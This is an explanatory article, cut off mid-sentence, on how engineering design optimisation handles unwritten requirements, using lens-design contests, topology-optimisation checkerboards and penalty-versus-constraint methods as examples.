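# How engineering design optimisation learned to encode tacit constraints into objective functions

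## Objective functions and the requirements designers leave unwritten

Engineering design optimisation uses numerical algorithms to choose the dimensions, shape or layout of something to be built. An engineer describes the object as a list of numbers, supplies a calculation that scores any such list, and runs a program, the optimiser, that changes the numbers until the score stops improving. Lens designers have worked this way since the early computer age. Structural engineers use it to decide where a part needs material, and chip designers use it to arrange the blocks of a processor.

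A persistent difficulty with the method is that an optimiser accounts only for what the engineer has written down. Engineers leave many requirements unwritten, often because any competent colleague would take them for granted.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

The textbook account, as Martins and Ning (2022) give it in *Engineering Design Optimization*, has three ingredients. The design variables are the numbers the optimiser may change, collected in a vector x. The objective function J(x) turns a design into one number, which by convention the optimiser makes as small as possible (to maximise something, minimise its negative). A constraint is a condition that a design must meet whatever its score. Together they give the general form:

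$$\text{minimise } J(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \le 0$$

Here g can stand for many conditions at once. A limit on stress, for example, becomes "stress minus permitted stress is at most zero".

The optimiser then runs a loop, starting from an initial design. A simulation computes J and g for the current design, and the algorithm uses the results to pick the next x. Many algorithms also use gradients, the rates at which J and g change as each variable changes. The loop stops when no nearby design does better. People choose the variables, objective and constraints beforehand, don't intervene while the loop runs, and inspect the result afterwards. They usually then rewrite the problem. Martins and Ning think a first formulation is unlikely to produce a valid and practical design.

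Deciding which quantity to optimise and which to constrain takes judgement. An engineer who minimises the stress in a structure will get a heavy, overdesigned one. Minimising weight with a constraint on stress is closer to what she wants. But minimising weight can also cause problems, such as a vehicle design that costs too much to manufacture.

The designs that satisfy every written constraint form the feasible region. Leaving out a constraint either enlarges that region or leaves it unchanged, so the best available score can improve but cannot get worse. If the best design that meets the missing requirement scores worse than the best design on the written problem, then the best design on the written problem must violate that requirement. An omission therefore does harm exactly when the requirement conflicts with the score, and its only numerical sign is a better score. Optimisers often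 stop at a local optimum, so this reasoning applies less exactly in practice.

### A lens, a bracket and a chip

A camera lens is a row of glass elements. The designer lets the optimiser vary the curvature of each surface, the thickness of each element and the air gaps between them. To score a candidate, the program traces rays from several points in the scene, in several colours, through different parts of the aperture, and bends each ray at each surface by Snell's law, n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂. All the rays from one point in the scene should land on one point in the image. They never quite do, and the objective adds up the squared misses. In slightly simplified notation from the draft textbook chapter *Lens optimization*:

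$$\Phi = \sum_{\text{scene points}} \; \sum_{\text{colours}} \; \sum_{\text{rays } i} w_i \, \lVert r_i - \bar r \rVert^2$$

where r_i is the place where ray i lands, r̄ is the place where it should land, and the weight w_i reflects how much the designer cares about that ray. Lens designers call Φ the merit function. The name is misleading, as the chapter *Automatic Lens Design* in the textbook *Modern Lens Design* points out, because Φ measures defects and a lower value is better.

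In an example from Los Alamos, Doyle's *Automatic Lens Design by Nonlinear Least Squares* starts with a lens made of two cemented pairs of elements, which has 23 adjustable numbers. Doyle then adds conditions that might make production cheaper, such as making two of the elements identical, making every surface spherical and fixing the overall length. This leaves eight adjustable numbers. He notes that the lens with 23 will in general perform better, and that the two solutions would coincide only by a highly improbable accident. Without those conditions, an optimiser would return the better-scoring but more awkward lens.

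The second problem is to design a bracket that is as stiff as possible for a fixed weight. Topology optimisation decides, point by point, where in a given region to put material. In *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization*, Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016) write the problem in the general form above, with the density of material at each point as the design variable. A density of one means solid and zero means empty, and the method permits values in between so that it can use gradients. The usual objective is compliance, a measure of how much the structure gives under load. *A Simple Introduction to the SiMPL Method for Density-Based Topology Optimization* (2024) uses a standard test case, a simple beam three times as long as it is high. Its region is divided into 768 × 256 cells, which makes 196,608 design variables, and material may fill 30 per cent of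 it. Apart from a smoothing step, the written problem consists of the load, the supports, the equations of elasticity and the cap on material, and includes nothing about how a workshop would make the beam.

On a chip, the large pre-designed blocks, such as memory arrays, are called macros, and someone has to decide where they go. Connections run between groups of pins on different blocks, and engineers call each group a net. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) states the problem in one line: choose positions that minimise wirelength, subject to zero overlap between macros. The wirelength is an estimate. For each net the program draws the smallest box that encloses all the pins and takes half the perimeter:

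$$\text{wirelength} = \sum_{\text{nets}} \left[ (\max x - \min x) + (\max y - \min y) \right]$$

A net with pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) contributes 3 + 4 = 7, whatever path the real wires later take.

Chip designers care about whether all the wires fit, how fast the chip runs and how much power it draws, but they learn this only after many further steps. Those steps can take weeks in realistic settings, according to *See it to Place it* (2026), which is too slow for an optimiser that must score many candidates. The optimiser therefore uses half-perimeter wirelength as a proxy, a quantity that is quick to compute and that it improves in place of the ones that matter. In *DiversePlace*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe wirelength as often correlated with the quality of the finished design, but warn that the layout with the shortest estimate may not be the best after the later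 steps. The spread of rays in a lens is likewise a geometric proxy for the sharpness of a photograph.

A bad proxy and a missing constraint can produce equally useless designs, but they are different faults. An engineer who uses a bad proxy has measured the wrong thing, while one who omits a constraint may have measured the right thing but forgotten to specify what else the design has to do.

### Tacit constraints

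A tacit constraint is a requirement that competent designers respect but have not written into the problem they give the optimiser. This use of "tacit" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of it. People recognise a face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. Polanyi mentions that witnesses could assemble a likeness from a British police file of 550 facial features, but that it could serve only as one clue among several.

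He explains this by distinguishing focal knowing, in which a person attends to something directly, from subsidiary knowing, in which a person relies on it while attending to something else. Someone recognising a friend attends to the friend and relies on the friend's facial features. She can report what she attends to, but can describe what she relies on only poorly or not at all.

Polanyi accepts that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which helps in training. But he thinks such studies are always incomplete, because a learner must also discover how to combine the movements. Similarly, he argues that a teacher's instructions work because an intelligent pupil fills the gap between what the teacher said and what the teacher meant. An optimiser does not fill that gap, so the engineer has to write down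 whatever the pupil would have filled in.

Much of what designers leave out is more ordinary than Polanyi's examples, though, and it helps to separate three cases.

Designers leave some requirements unwritten even though everyone knows them, such as the rule that a plate cannot have negative thickness. Martins and Ning note that an optimiser minimising weight without a lower bound on thickness will produce negative thicknesses, because these give negative weight. A less obvious example comes from the lens designer David Shafer. Some optical systems form an intermediate image partway along, and Shafer (2017), in *Design methods*, does not put a lens exactly there, because any dust or scratches on the glass would be in focus. In the design he describes, he splits that lens in two and puts one half on either side of the image. Once a designer thinks of such a rule, she can fairly easily state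 it in a sentence and turn it into a minimum distance.

Experts recognise other requirements that they cannot readily put into numbers. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Re2MaP* that human experts still largely decide the final macro layout in industrial chip design, despite decades of research and mature commercial tools. They attribute this partly to demands that vary from project to project, such as grouping related macros, arranging them regularly, keeping blocks to the edge of the chip and leaving room near its external connections. They judge that programs that optimise a smooth numerical formula cannot fully encode such demands. This is a claim about existing methods more than about the demands themselves, since Shi and colleagues write several of them into their own cost function.

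Some requirements are unknown to everyone until something fails. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, describe a related category, the hidden constraint, which is not explicitly known to the optimiser. It typically comes to light when a simulation crashes, and if there are several hidden constraints, the crash does not show which one the design violated. A violation can also pass unnoticed. The earliest use of the term they found, from 1967, concerned the design of a condenser. After the program had evaluated a design, someone still had to check that the flow was of the type for which the equations were valid. The category also includes constraints that the engineer knows but the program does not. The alternative names they list, "Unknown", "Unspecified" and "Forgotten", cover both situations. An engineer can recover a forgotten requirement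 by thinking harder or asking a colleague, but has to run a test to discover an unknown one.

### Why hand design kept to the unwritten rules

Before computers, lens designers traced rays with logarithm tables. Hopkins (1967), in *Optical Design and Underwater Photography*, says this took 10 or 15 minutes per surface, while Shannon, in *The Changing Nature Of Lens Design*, says it took 15 or 20. At Hopkins's rate, tracing one ray through the six surfaces of Doyle's lens would take 60 to 90 minutes. By 1967 a computer needed about a thousandth of a second per surface.

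When each ray takes an hour to trace, a designer doesn't try lenses at random, but starts from a form that already works and changes one or two things that experience suggests. Doyle lists what she settles before optimisation begins: the number of surfaces, the colours to correct for, the glasses, the size of the camera box and the family of surface shapes. Each choice rules out many unbuildable lenses without anyone having to mention them. A negative thickness never comes up, because she is thinking of pieces of glass. She also looks at every intermediate design and would stop if one began to look odd. Staying close to a lens that a factory has already made even helps her meet requirements she has never heard of, since the new lens will probably satisfy whatever the old one did.

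Hand design also had failures. Hopkins describes the average commercial lens of the period as the product of "arduous trial and error": the designer made estimates, had a sample built to see how it performed, and sooner or later a competitor improved on the lens. But these errors mostly occurred in designs close to ones people knew how to make.

An optimiser lacks the designer's caution. It moves wherever the objective J falls and the constraints g permit, and it is fast enough to travel far from the starting design. Designers were cautious partly because of what they knew and partly because calculation was laborious. The computer removed the labour but did not supply the knowledge. Brixner's *Automatic Lens Design for Nonexperts* already warns that the Los Alamos program tended to find its best solutions among lenses impossible to build.

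### What lens designers expected of automation

Optical design moved to computers quickly. Laser Focus World's *Photonic frontiers optical design software looking back looking forward* dates the first computer ray tracing at the University of Rochester to 1953, and quotes Hopkins writing in 1962 that practically all geometrical optical design was now done on digital computers. Donald Feder of Eastman Kodak surveyed the field in *Automatic Optical Design* (1963), which Hopkins cites for programs that could design a lens automatically "to a certain extent". In a passage that Doyle quotes, Feder observes that when the least-squares method fails, it swings wildly around the minimum without getting close, and that this seemed to be its normal behaviour in optical design.

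Opinions differed on the specialist's future role. Brixner expected the new programs to let an engineer with no training in optics design the lens for her own instrument, without "direction by the skilled specialist at every stage". But the program had no place for some of the specialist's knowledge, so he passed it on in written instructions. He told the engineer to start from a popular lens type, to prefer glasses that suppliers list as readily available (a sign that successful designs use them), and to limit the number of surfaces to reduce cost and make construction easier.

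Hopkins thought the claim that anyone could use such programs was "simply not true". He describes informal contests in which several designers worked to the same requirements, each using their own program. Every design submitted was better than the one before, and he says that knowing what they had to beat made a big difference. The same written requirements thus left room for very different lenses, although it is unclear how much of the improvement came from skill, because the programs differed too. Two decades later, Hopkins (1988) judged in *Optical Design 1937 To 1988 Where To From Here?* that the software could handle almost any problem. He described the designer's task as understanding the requirements, choosing a reasonable starting configuration and making wise trade-offs between conflicting conditions.

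## How optimisers arrive at designs nobody can build

Optimisers arrive at unbuildable designs in two main ways. Sometimes the engineer has left a quantity out of the problem statement, so nothing keeps it within sensible limits. Other times the simulation is inaccurate for certain designs, and the optimiser settles on them because the error makes them score well.

### What happens to a quantity that nobody scores

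Suppose an engineer cares about both the blur of a lens and its length L, and that blur falls with length as a/L for some constant a. If each extra millimetre costs her c, she wants to minimise

$$\frac{a}{L} + cL$$

which is smallest at L = √(a/c). Now suppose she writes down only the blur. This amounts to setting c to zero, and the best length becomes infinite. Each extra metre helps less than the last, but any improvement counts, however tiny. No real lens follows this formula exactly, and a real search stops somewhere, either at a bound or where the improvement runs out. But the stopping point has nothing to do with what length costs.

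Alternatively, length may not affect the blur. The search could then leave the length at any value, so an extreme value doesn't prove that going to the extreme helped.

### The monochromatic quartet

The International Lens Design Conference traditionally sets its participants a problem or two, which *1990 International Lens Design Conference lens design problems* (Clark and Londono, 1991) describes as meant to be enjoyable and instructive. One of the 1990 problems was the "monochromatic quartet", organised by Donald O'Shea. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) reproduces the rules. Entrants had to design a lens from four elements of the same ordinary glass, with a focal length of 100 mm and an aperture one third of that in diameter. The lens had to work at a single wavelength for distant objects up to 15° off the axis. All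 surfaces had to be spherical and every element at least 2 mm thick, with distortion below 1 per cent and no clipping of the light at the edges. The score was the average blur at 0°, 10.5° and 15°.

Under the rules, there was "no upper limit on the size of the lens", and entrants could put the stop, the opening that limits the light, anywhere. The rules did not cover weight, cost, or the space between the last element and the image.

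*MQUARTET.LEN*, a page from the lens design software maker Lambda Research, reports 44 submissions, of which the top five were essentially the same. According to Beaulieu and colleagues, the 11 best fell into two families, and the organisers concluded that these appeared to be the best solutions possible.

The best contest lens was already odd. The dimensions that Beaulieu and colleagues list add up to a length of about 345 mm, nearly all of it glass. Two elements are exactly 2 mm thick, the minimum allowed. Another is a block 218 mm long with the stop inside it, so a workshop would have to cut the block to put the stop in. The last surface is 0.1 mm from the image. At that distance, the light heading for any one image point is about 0.03 mm wide, so a speck of dust that size on the glass would block it. Shafer's rule about keeping glass away from an image is meant to prevent this.

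Beaulieu and colleagues then gave the problem to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate designs, favours the better ones, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. They stored each dimension as a fixed string of bits, so each needed a set range. They allowed up to 250 mm for each element and gap, which they thought was enough to cover "all physically feasible solutions". The best lens from 30 runs with populations of 5,000 had a blur of 0.0019 mm, compared with 0.0024 mm for the best contest entry. A further search starting from that lens reduced the blur to 0.0016 mm. Both of their lenses were about 0.6 m long.

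The same group, joined by the optical designer Simon Thibault, later combined a different evolutionary method with the local optimiser from a commercial lens design program. Their slides for *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) report a blur of 0.00167 mm for the best result, 23 per cent less than the 0.00218 mm of the best contest entry. The same slide gives the length of the lens as 23 metres.

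The figures don't show that the extra 22 metres made the lens sharper. The 0.6 m lens improved on the contest entry by 34 per cent, more than the 23 m lens did. The two comparisons used different software, which is why the contest lens has two different blur figures, and Beaulieu and colleagues warn that blurs this small are hard to measure accurately. So we can't rank the two evolved lenses with confidence. Still, the length may well have drifted to 23 m without improving sharpness much. The 250 mm range in the earlier search had limited the lens's size, although the researchers hadn't intended it to.

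The problem as written allowed a 23 m lens, but a search would not necessarily find one. Gagné and colleagues ran a second evolutionary method on the same problem, and it returned a lens with a blur of 0.00393 mm, which would have placed it in the middle of the 1990 ranking. The method had apparently rediscovered a design that the human experts had already proposed.

The rules also left out blur between the three scored angles. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues plotted the blur of this second lens at every angle and found that the best contest lens was more uniform across the field. Their optical comparison does not discuss the second lens's length.

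The story is now best known from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes whose many authors include the lens researchers. There, the evolved lens beats the contest entries "by a factor of two" and has an element over 20 metres thick. The slides give a factor of about 1.3. Thibault and colleagues report a factor of almost two, but for another lens. Lehman and colleagues conclude that scoring functions often omit what experts know implicitly, because the experts never thought to exclude such ridiculous solutions. This doesn't quite fit the quartet, because the organisers had thought about size and chosen not to limit it.

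Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary search to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring each layout by a standard criterion from geology. The search produced layouts with very high scores, but an expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could consider them a solution, because they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

The quartet does show how the same kind of search behaves with and without a limit on size. Thibault and colleagues also tried their methods on a real commission, a camera lens whose specification capped the length at 44 mm and the diameter of each element at 30 mm. The evolved lens stayed within the specification. According to Gagné and colleagues' slides, it also focused 75 per cent of the light into a circle 11.68 micrometres across, compared with 33.3 for the experts' lens. However, ordinary manufacturing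 errors degraded it far more than they did the experts' design, and the score had not included them.

### Human contestants do the same

Lens designers know what a factory can make, but they too submit absurd lenses when only the score counts. In the 2010 International Optical Design Conference (IODC) contest, every surface had to be either flat or curved to the same radius, and the score was the width of the incoming beam multiplied by the angle of view. *The 2010 IODC lens design problem* (Juergens, 2010) reports 37 entries from eight countries, all with a focal length of 100 mm. The lenses had from 3 to 64 elements and ranged in length from 105 mm to 3.6 km.

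The 2017 problem left out focal length and the other traditional specifications. Entrants had to make the used diameters of certain ball-shaped elements as large as possible while keeping the image about as sharp as diffraction allows. Juergens (2017) reports in *The 2017 IODC lens design problem* that Takeshi Akiyama's winning lens, which had 54 elements, was 19,443 mm long, nearly a million times its focal length of 0.02 mm. It scored 398.04 out of a possible 400.

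These contestants used optimisation software, so their entries aren't evidence of what people would do unaided. But they could see the drawings before submitting them. An optimiser returns a 3.6 km lens because nothing in the problem it was given penalises one. The designer who submitted such a lens presumably knew that it was absurd and that the rules did not penalise it.

Adding the missing quantity to the score can push a different quantity to an extreme. In 1994 the organisers penalised length by asking entrants to fit a lens of given performance into the smallest possible cylinder. Kuper and Harris, of the software company Optical Research Associates, describe producing the winning solutions with their own optimiser. In most runs they required every element to be at least about 1 mm thick, which they call reasonable. For the final run they cut this minimum to 0.05 mm, thinner than a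 sheet of office paper, to reduce the volume slightly further.

Lens designers understood the limits of such results. Williamson (1992), in *Monochromatic quartet explained*, traces one quartet solution to the photographic and chip-printing lenses that inspired it. He concedes that the solution is impractical, but points out that the problem did not require it to be practical. He also shows that a design that breaks the rule against mirrors performs significantly better. In his view, even the global optimum is the best design only within a given set of constraints.

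### When the simulation is wrong

All the lenses above would perform roughly as computed if someone could make them exactly as drawn, because Snell's law holds even for a 23 m lens. Other designs score well only because the calculation is wrong.

Lehman and colleagues describe how, in 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design control software for the cable that stops an aircraft on a carrier deck. Designs scored better when they put less force on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, which the program recorded as zero.

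Early users of topology optimisation often found that parts of their optimised structures consisted of alternating solid and empty cells, like a chessboard. These patterns came from an error in how the program calculated stiffness. Researchers at first believed they were some sort of optimal microstructure, according to *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998).

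The program uses the finite element method, which divides the structure into small cells, usually squares. It calculates how far each corner moves under load and fills in the movement inside each cell with a simple formula. In a checkerboard, each solid cell touches other solid cells only at its corners. Real squares joined this way would have almost no stiffness, because a corner has no area to carry force and the material around it would give way. The calculation goes wrong as follows:

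1. Two solid cells that meet at a corner share that corner in the program, so they have to move together there, as if someone had welded them.
2. Suppose the load stretches the whole checkerboard evenly. The two solid cells at each corner lie diagonally opposite each other and pull on it equally, in opposite directions. The forces cancel, so the corner stays where an even stretch puts it.
3. Each solid cell therefore carries as much force as it would in an unbroken sheet. The formula inside the cell is too simple to represent the local deformation that would make a real corner give way.
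4. Half the cells are solid, so the program credits the checkerboard with half the stiffness of a solid sheet.

Programs usually discourage in-between densities by making them inefficient. A cell of density ρ gets ρᵖ times the stiffness of solid material, and Lazarov and colleagues note that p = 3 usually gives clear solid-and-empty designs. An even grey sheet of density one half then gets (½)³, or an eighth, of the full stiffness. A checkerboard of solid and empty cells contains the same amount of material but appears to have half the full stiffness, four times as much as the grey sheet.

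There is a more general reason why the error makes structures look too stiff. A loaded elastic structure settles into the displacement u that minimises its potential energy Π, and its compliance C (how much it gives) is

$$C = -2 \min_{u} \Pi(u)$$

A finite element program searches only the displacements that its cells can represent. The minimum potential energy it finds therefore can't be lower than the true minimum, so it can only underestimate the compliance. This error can change the ranking of designs because it varies between them. It is small for a bar many cells thick and huge for a checkerboard, so an optimiser that compares the two wrongly picks the checkerboard.

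Sigmund and Petersson summarise two studies that established that the stiffness was artificial. Díaz and Sigmund compared the discretised model's stiffness for checkerboards with that of evenly distributed material, and concluded that the model overestimated the checkerboards' stiffness. Jog and Haber examined whether the discretised equations for a small change in the design have more than one solution. If they do, a spurious pattern of densities can appear. Their analysis gave engineers a test for choosing reliable cells before running an optimisation.

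One remedy is to use cells with eight or nine calculation points, which can deform in more ways. These take substantially more computing time and don't always work. In one example, they prevented checkerboards only while p stayed below 2.29, well short of the usual 3. A higher p penalises grey material more, so even a slight overestimate of the checkerboard's stiffness makes it score better than grey. Engineers more often use filters that average information over neighbouring cells.

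Sigmund and Petersson warn against smoothing the finished image to remove the checkerboard pattern, which many commercial programs did automatically. The smoothed image looks like a reasonable structure, but the optimiser chose its layout using false stiffness values, and the engineer can no longer see the pattern that would have revealed the error.

### Finer grids and thinner members

Using smaller cells is a natural response to a bad simulation, but in topology optimisation it exposes another problem, mesh dependence. Sigmund and Petersson show a standard beam optimised on a grid of 600 cells and again on one of 5,400. The finer grid gives a different and much more intricate structure, with more and thinner members, when it should give the same structure with smoother edges.

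The problem of finding the stiffest layout of solid and empty regions for a given weight generally has no solution, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. Replacing a structure's members with a larger number of thinner ones, which leaves more holes, usually makes it stiffer for the same weight. The same step then works on the new structure, without end. The designs approach a composite material with infinitely fine holes, which is no longer a layout of solid and empty regions. On any particular grid there is a best design, but only because no member can be thinner than one cell.

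Some structures can be divided into finer members without performing any better. For a part pulled in only one direction, a single thick bar is exactly as good as several thin bars with the same total cross-section. The program may return either, and a finer grid allows more ways to divide the bar.

Mesh dependence is therefore more like the 23 m lens than the checkerboard. The fine members really are at least as stiff as the thick ones, but the optimisation problem leaves out the cost of making them. A coarse grid hides this omission, much as the 250 mm range did in the first evolutionary search for the quartet, because its cells are too large to form fine members. Engineers can ensure that a solution exists either by allowing composites, which are generally hard to manufacture, or by limiting how finely the material may vary. Sigmund and Petersson distrust rules of thumb that only tidy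 up the result on one grid, writing that these produce "pictures that people want to see" without anyone knowing what problem the pictures solve.

### Wrong objective or wrong model

An engineer can often tell which fault produced a bad design by scoring it again with a more accurate simulation. If the score drops sharply, as it does for a checkerboard or Feldt's aircraft brake, the model was wrong. If the score stays high but the design is still useless, as with the 23 m lens and the intricate beam, the written problem is missing something.

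The distinction matters because the remedy for either fault does little for the other. More exact ray tracing would only confirm that the long lens is sharp, while a limit on length would have fixed the design. The beam with the checkerboard needed no added constraint to make stiffness the right goal, because the program had simply miscalculated the stiffness. A finer grid can even make matters worse if the problem lacks a minimum thickness. Chip layouts with a short estimated wirelength but no room for the actual wires fall between the two faults, because the estimate is a deliberately crude model of the wiring that also serves as the objective.

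Some impossible designs can be prevented either by correcting the model or by adding a constraint. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used their well-tested energy model to score each arrangement. The search put every atom at the same point. The model gave the wrong energy for overlapping atoms, but one could also say that the search lacked a rule that atoms must keep apart. The physicists patched the model to prevent the overlap. When the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, they ended the collaboration.

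## Penalty terms, hard limits and the choice of weights

When a design comes out too long or too thin, the engineer has to put the missing requirement into the calculation. She can add a penalty term, which grows the further the design strays from the requirement, or set a hard limit that the design cannot break. Lens designers were using both methods by the mid-1960s, and structural engineers and chip designers have since faced much the same choice.

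### Weights in the merit function

The weighted sum of squares in a lens's merit function can include errors other than the misses of rays:

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_i w_i \, e_i(x)^2$$

An error e_i can also be the difference between the lens's focal length and the one the customer ordered, or the amount by which the lens is too long. The arithmetic is the same for every error, so a designer can add a requirement by adding a term.

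The weight is hard to choose because excess length and blur go into the same sum, and someone has to decide how much blur a millimetre of length is worth. In his Tokyo lecture *Automatic Lens Design by Statistical Analysis*, Brixner (1964) explains that the Los Alamos program measured three defects in each of up to seven images, which gave the designer up to 21 weights to choose. He adds that a defect with a weight of zero may still change in size as the program reduces the others.

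Designers still choose weights by judgement. In *LensDesigner* (2026), a language model plans the larger changes to a lens and a commercial program, OpticStudio, makes the fine adjustments. The merit function gives blur a weight of 4, 5 or 6, rising towards the edge of the picture. The other weights are 1 for focal length, 2 for excess length and 50 for a minimum glass thickness of 2 mm. The length term is one-sided, so a lens shorter than the limit incurs no penalty. The paper explains why some weights should be larger than others, but not why the thickness weight should be 50 rather than 20 or 200.

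### Damped least squares

The usual way to reduce Φ is damped least squares, which Rayces and Rosete-Aguilar (2002), in *Critical view of three lens design methods*, attribute to Levenberg. Each round has four steps:

1. The program traces rays through the current lens and lists the errors in a vector e, with each error multiplied by the square root of its weight.
2. It changes each variable slightly, records how every error responds, and stores these rates of change in a matrix A.
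3. It assumes that the errors change in straight lines, so that altering the variables by Δx would turn e into e + AΔx.
4. It picks the Δx that minimises ‖e + AΔx‖² + λ‖Δx‖², where λ is a positive number, the damping.

The answer to the last step is

$$\Delta x = -(A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^{T} e$$

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which often fails because real errors do not change in straight lines. Doyle shows how badly with a simple test, fitting a circle to five points that lie on a circle of radius 100. Starting from a guess of radius 1, the first full step gives a radius of 4,059.5. He recommends keeping the direction of the step and trying shorter lengths. In the test, a step one thirty-second as long gives a radius of 128.

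Damping also shortens the step, but it changes the direction too, by holding back variables that barely affect the errors. This helps when a computer cannot distinguish the effects of some variables. When Doyle tried to vary 12 quantities in a lens, his computer could distinguish the effects of at most ten. The matrix AᵀA then has no reliable inverse, but adding λ along its diagonal produces a matrix that does. Harris and Hayford (1980), in *New Developments In CODE V Optimization*, describe an equation solver that handles such redundant variables separately, so that designers can reserve damping for errors that respond nonlinearly to the variables.

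The damping term λ‖Δx‖² is itself a penalty on moving away from the current lens. It restores a little of the caution of designing by hand. But the program measures the distance from the latest lens, not the original, so many small steps can still add up to a very strange design.

### Limits in the early programs

The Los Alamos program that Brixner used did not enforce limits automatically. It most often violated the minimum thickness between surfaces, which was zero unless the designer entered another value. After a violation, the program printed the type and location of the error and tried to return to the last acceptable lens. If it couldn't, it stopped. Doyle adds that the program could also continue with a lens whose surfaces had switched places, in case they switched back.

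Brixner therefore did much of the work by hand. For a 600 mm camera lens, he started with eight flat sheets of glass, each 32 mm thick and 70 mm apart, and let the program vary only the curvatures. Later he adjusted the thicknesses himself to make the elements "practical for construction".

Doyle's replacement program added several limits, including one on the edges of the glass. Suppose both faces of a lens bulge outwards with a radius of curvature of 50 mm, and the lens is 40 mm across. Each face falls away by 50 − √(50² − 20²) = 4.17 mm between the centre and the rim. A lens 7.35 mm thick in the middle then has an edge thickness of 7.35 − 8.35 = −1 mm, because the faces cross before they reach the rim. The program can still trace a ray through this region by letting it meet the back face before the front one. Doyle's program detects the reversed order and adds a penalty, which starts slightly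 before the faces cross to leave a margin.

Doyle also had to deal with rays that never reach the image. A lost ray has no landing point and adds nothing to the blur, so a lens could score better by losing its worst rays. He therefore measures how far each lost ray was from getting through. If a ray missed a surface, for example, the formula for the crossing point contains the square root of a negative number, and he uses the size of that number as the error, which the search can gradually reduce. The merit function for a six-element camera lens in *Lens-descriptor guided evolutionary algorithm for optimization of complex optical systems* (2026) still has separate penalties for lost rays and for rays that travel backwards through the edge of an element.

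Doyle used ordinary penalty terms for upper limits on centre thickness, because a lens that is slightly too thick is still physically possible. He rejected them for lower limits, because a penalty acts only after the program has passed the limit, and by then it may be evaluating a lens with negative thickness. His program instead calculates in advance how far it can go before any spacing reaches its lower limit, and searches no further. It then holds that spacing fixed for a set number of rounds.

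*LensDesigner* also freezes the glass thicknesses during the final optimisation, because otherwise the optimiser frequently shrinks them to almost nothing and returns hourglass-shaped elements. The paper calls its thickness term of weight 50 a "hard constraint", but the term is constant while the thicknesses are frozen, so its weight has no effect at this stage.

### What a finite weight leaves behind

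A small example shows why a weight can't fully replace a limit. Let t be the edge thickness of an element in millimetres. Suppose that image quality alone is best at t = −1, the impossible lens above, and that the workshop needs at least 1 mm. With a penalty of weight w, the designer minimises

$$(t+1)^2 + w(1-t)^2$$

(A one-sided penalty gives the same answer, because the solution stays below 1 mm.) Setting the slope to zero gives 2(t + 1) = 2w(1 − t), and so

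$$t = \frac{w-1}{w+1}$$

| Weight w | Edge thickness | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 mm | 1 mm |
| 9 | 0.8 mm | 0.2 mm |
| 99 | 0.98 mm | 0.02 mm |
| 999 | 0.998 mm | 0.002 mm |

The shortfall is 2/(w + 1), which never reaches zero because a squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, t = 1. The blur still improves there as the edge gets thinner, so the edge with the best score is always slightly thinner than the limit.

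A shortfall of 0.02 mm may not matter to a workshop, and a designer can compensate by setting a thicker target than she needs. With w = 9, a target of 1.22 mm would produce an edge of 1 mm. But she can work out that target only if she knows how much thinning the edge reduces the blur, and on a real lens this changes as the design changes.

Very large weights cause a different problem by slowing the search. Suppose the blur also depends on a second variable s, through a term s². With w = 99, the total curves 100 times more sharply along t than along s. A simple search that steps downhill in proportion to the slope must take tiny steps to avoid overshooting in t, so each step removes at most 2 per cent of the error in s. Mathematicians call such a problem badly conditioned. Damped least squares works better, because the matrix A records how strongly each variable affects each error. But on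 a real lens the edge thickness depends on several variables at once, and the lenses that meet the limit lie along a curved path. A straight step soon leaves that path and incurs a huge penalty, so the program has to take a shorter step.

The shortfall comes from squaring the violation. If the penalty is w(1 − t) below the limit and zero above it, any weight of 4 or more gives exactly 1 mm. However, the slope of this penalty jumps at the limit, which makes methods that rely on slopes unreliable there.

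The merit function in *Neuro-inspired automated lens design* (2025) adds the root-mean-square image error to the root-mean-square violation of the physical limits. When a lens breaks only one limit, the second term grows in proportion to the violation. However, the formula divides by the total weight of all the limits, so each additional limit that the lens meets reduces the penalty. With 100 equally weighted limits, a single violation adds a tenth of the penalty it would add if that limit were the only one.

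### Spencer's constraints and Glatzel's targets

In the method that Rayces and Rosete-Aguilar attribute to Gordon Spencer, some conditions are exact and the rest stay in the weighted sum. If the exact conditions require a change d, and the matrix B records how they respond to the variables, each round solves two equations together:

$$(A^{T}A + \lambda I)\,\Delta x + B^{T}\mu = -A^{T}e, \qquad B\,\Delta x = d$$

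The new unknowns μ are Lagrange multipliers. They take whatever values make the exact conditions hold, so the designer does not have to choose weights. In the edge example, the answer is t = 1 with a multiplier of 4. The multiplier also gives the rate at which the blur score would improve if the workshop could accept a thinner edge.

Rayces and Rosete-Aguilar argue that a designer should be able to make steps as short as she likes, because a leap can land the search in a poor region that is hard to leave. They report a discontinuity in Spencer's method. The two equations above show one way a leap can occur. Raising λ shrinks an ordinary damped step towards zero but does not affect the requirement BΔx = d. If an edge is 3 mm too thin when the limit comes into force, the next step must add all 3 mm, however heavy the damping. The equations also have no solution if two exact conditions contradict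 each other. Penalty terms would return a compromise, which may be more convenient but can hide the contradiction from the designer.

Erhard Glatzel's adaptive method largely avoids trading one error against another. The designer gives each quantity a target or an acceptable range, and the program starts with only a few of them. While there are fewer targets than variables, many different changes would meet them all, and the program picks the smallest:

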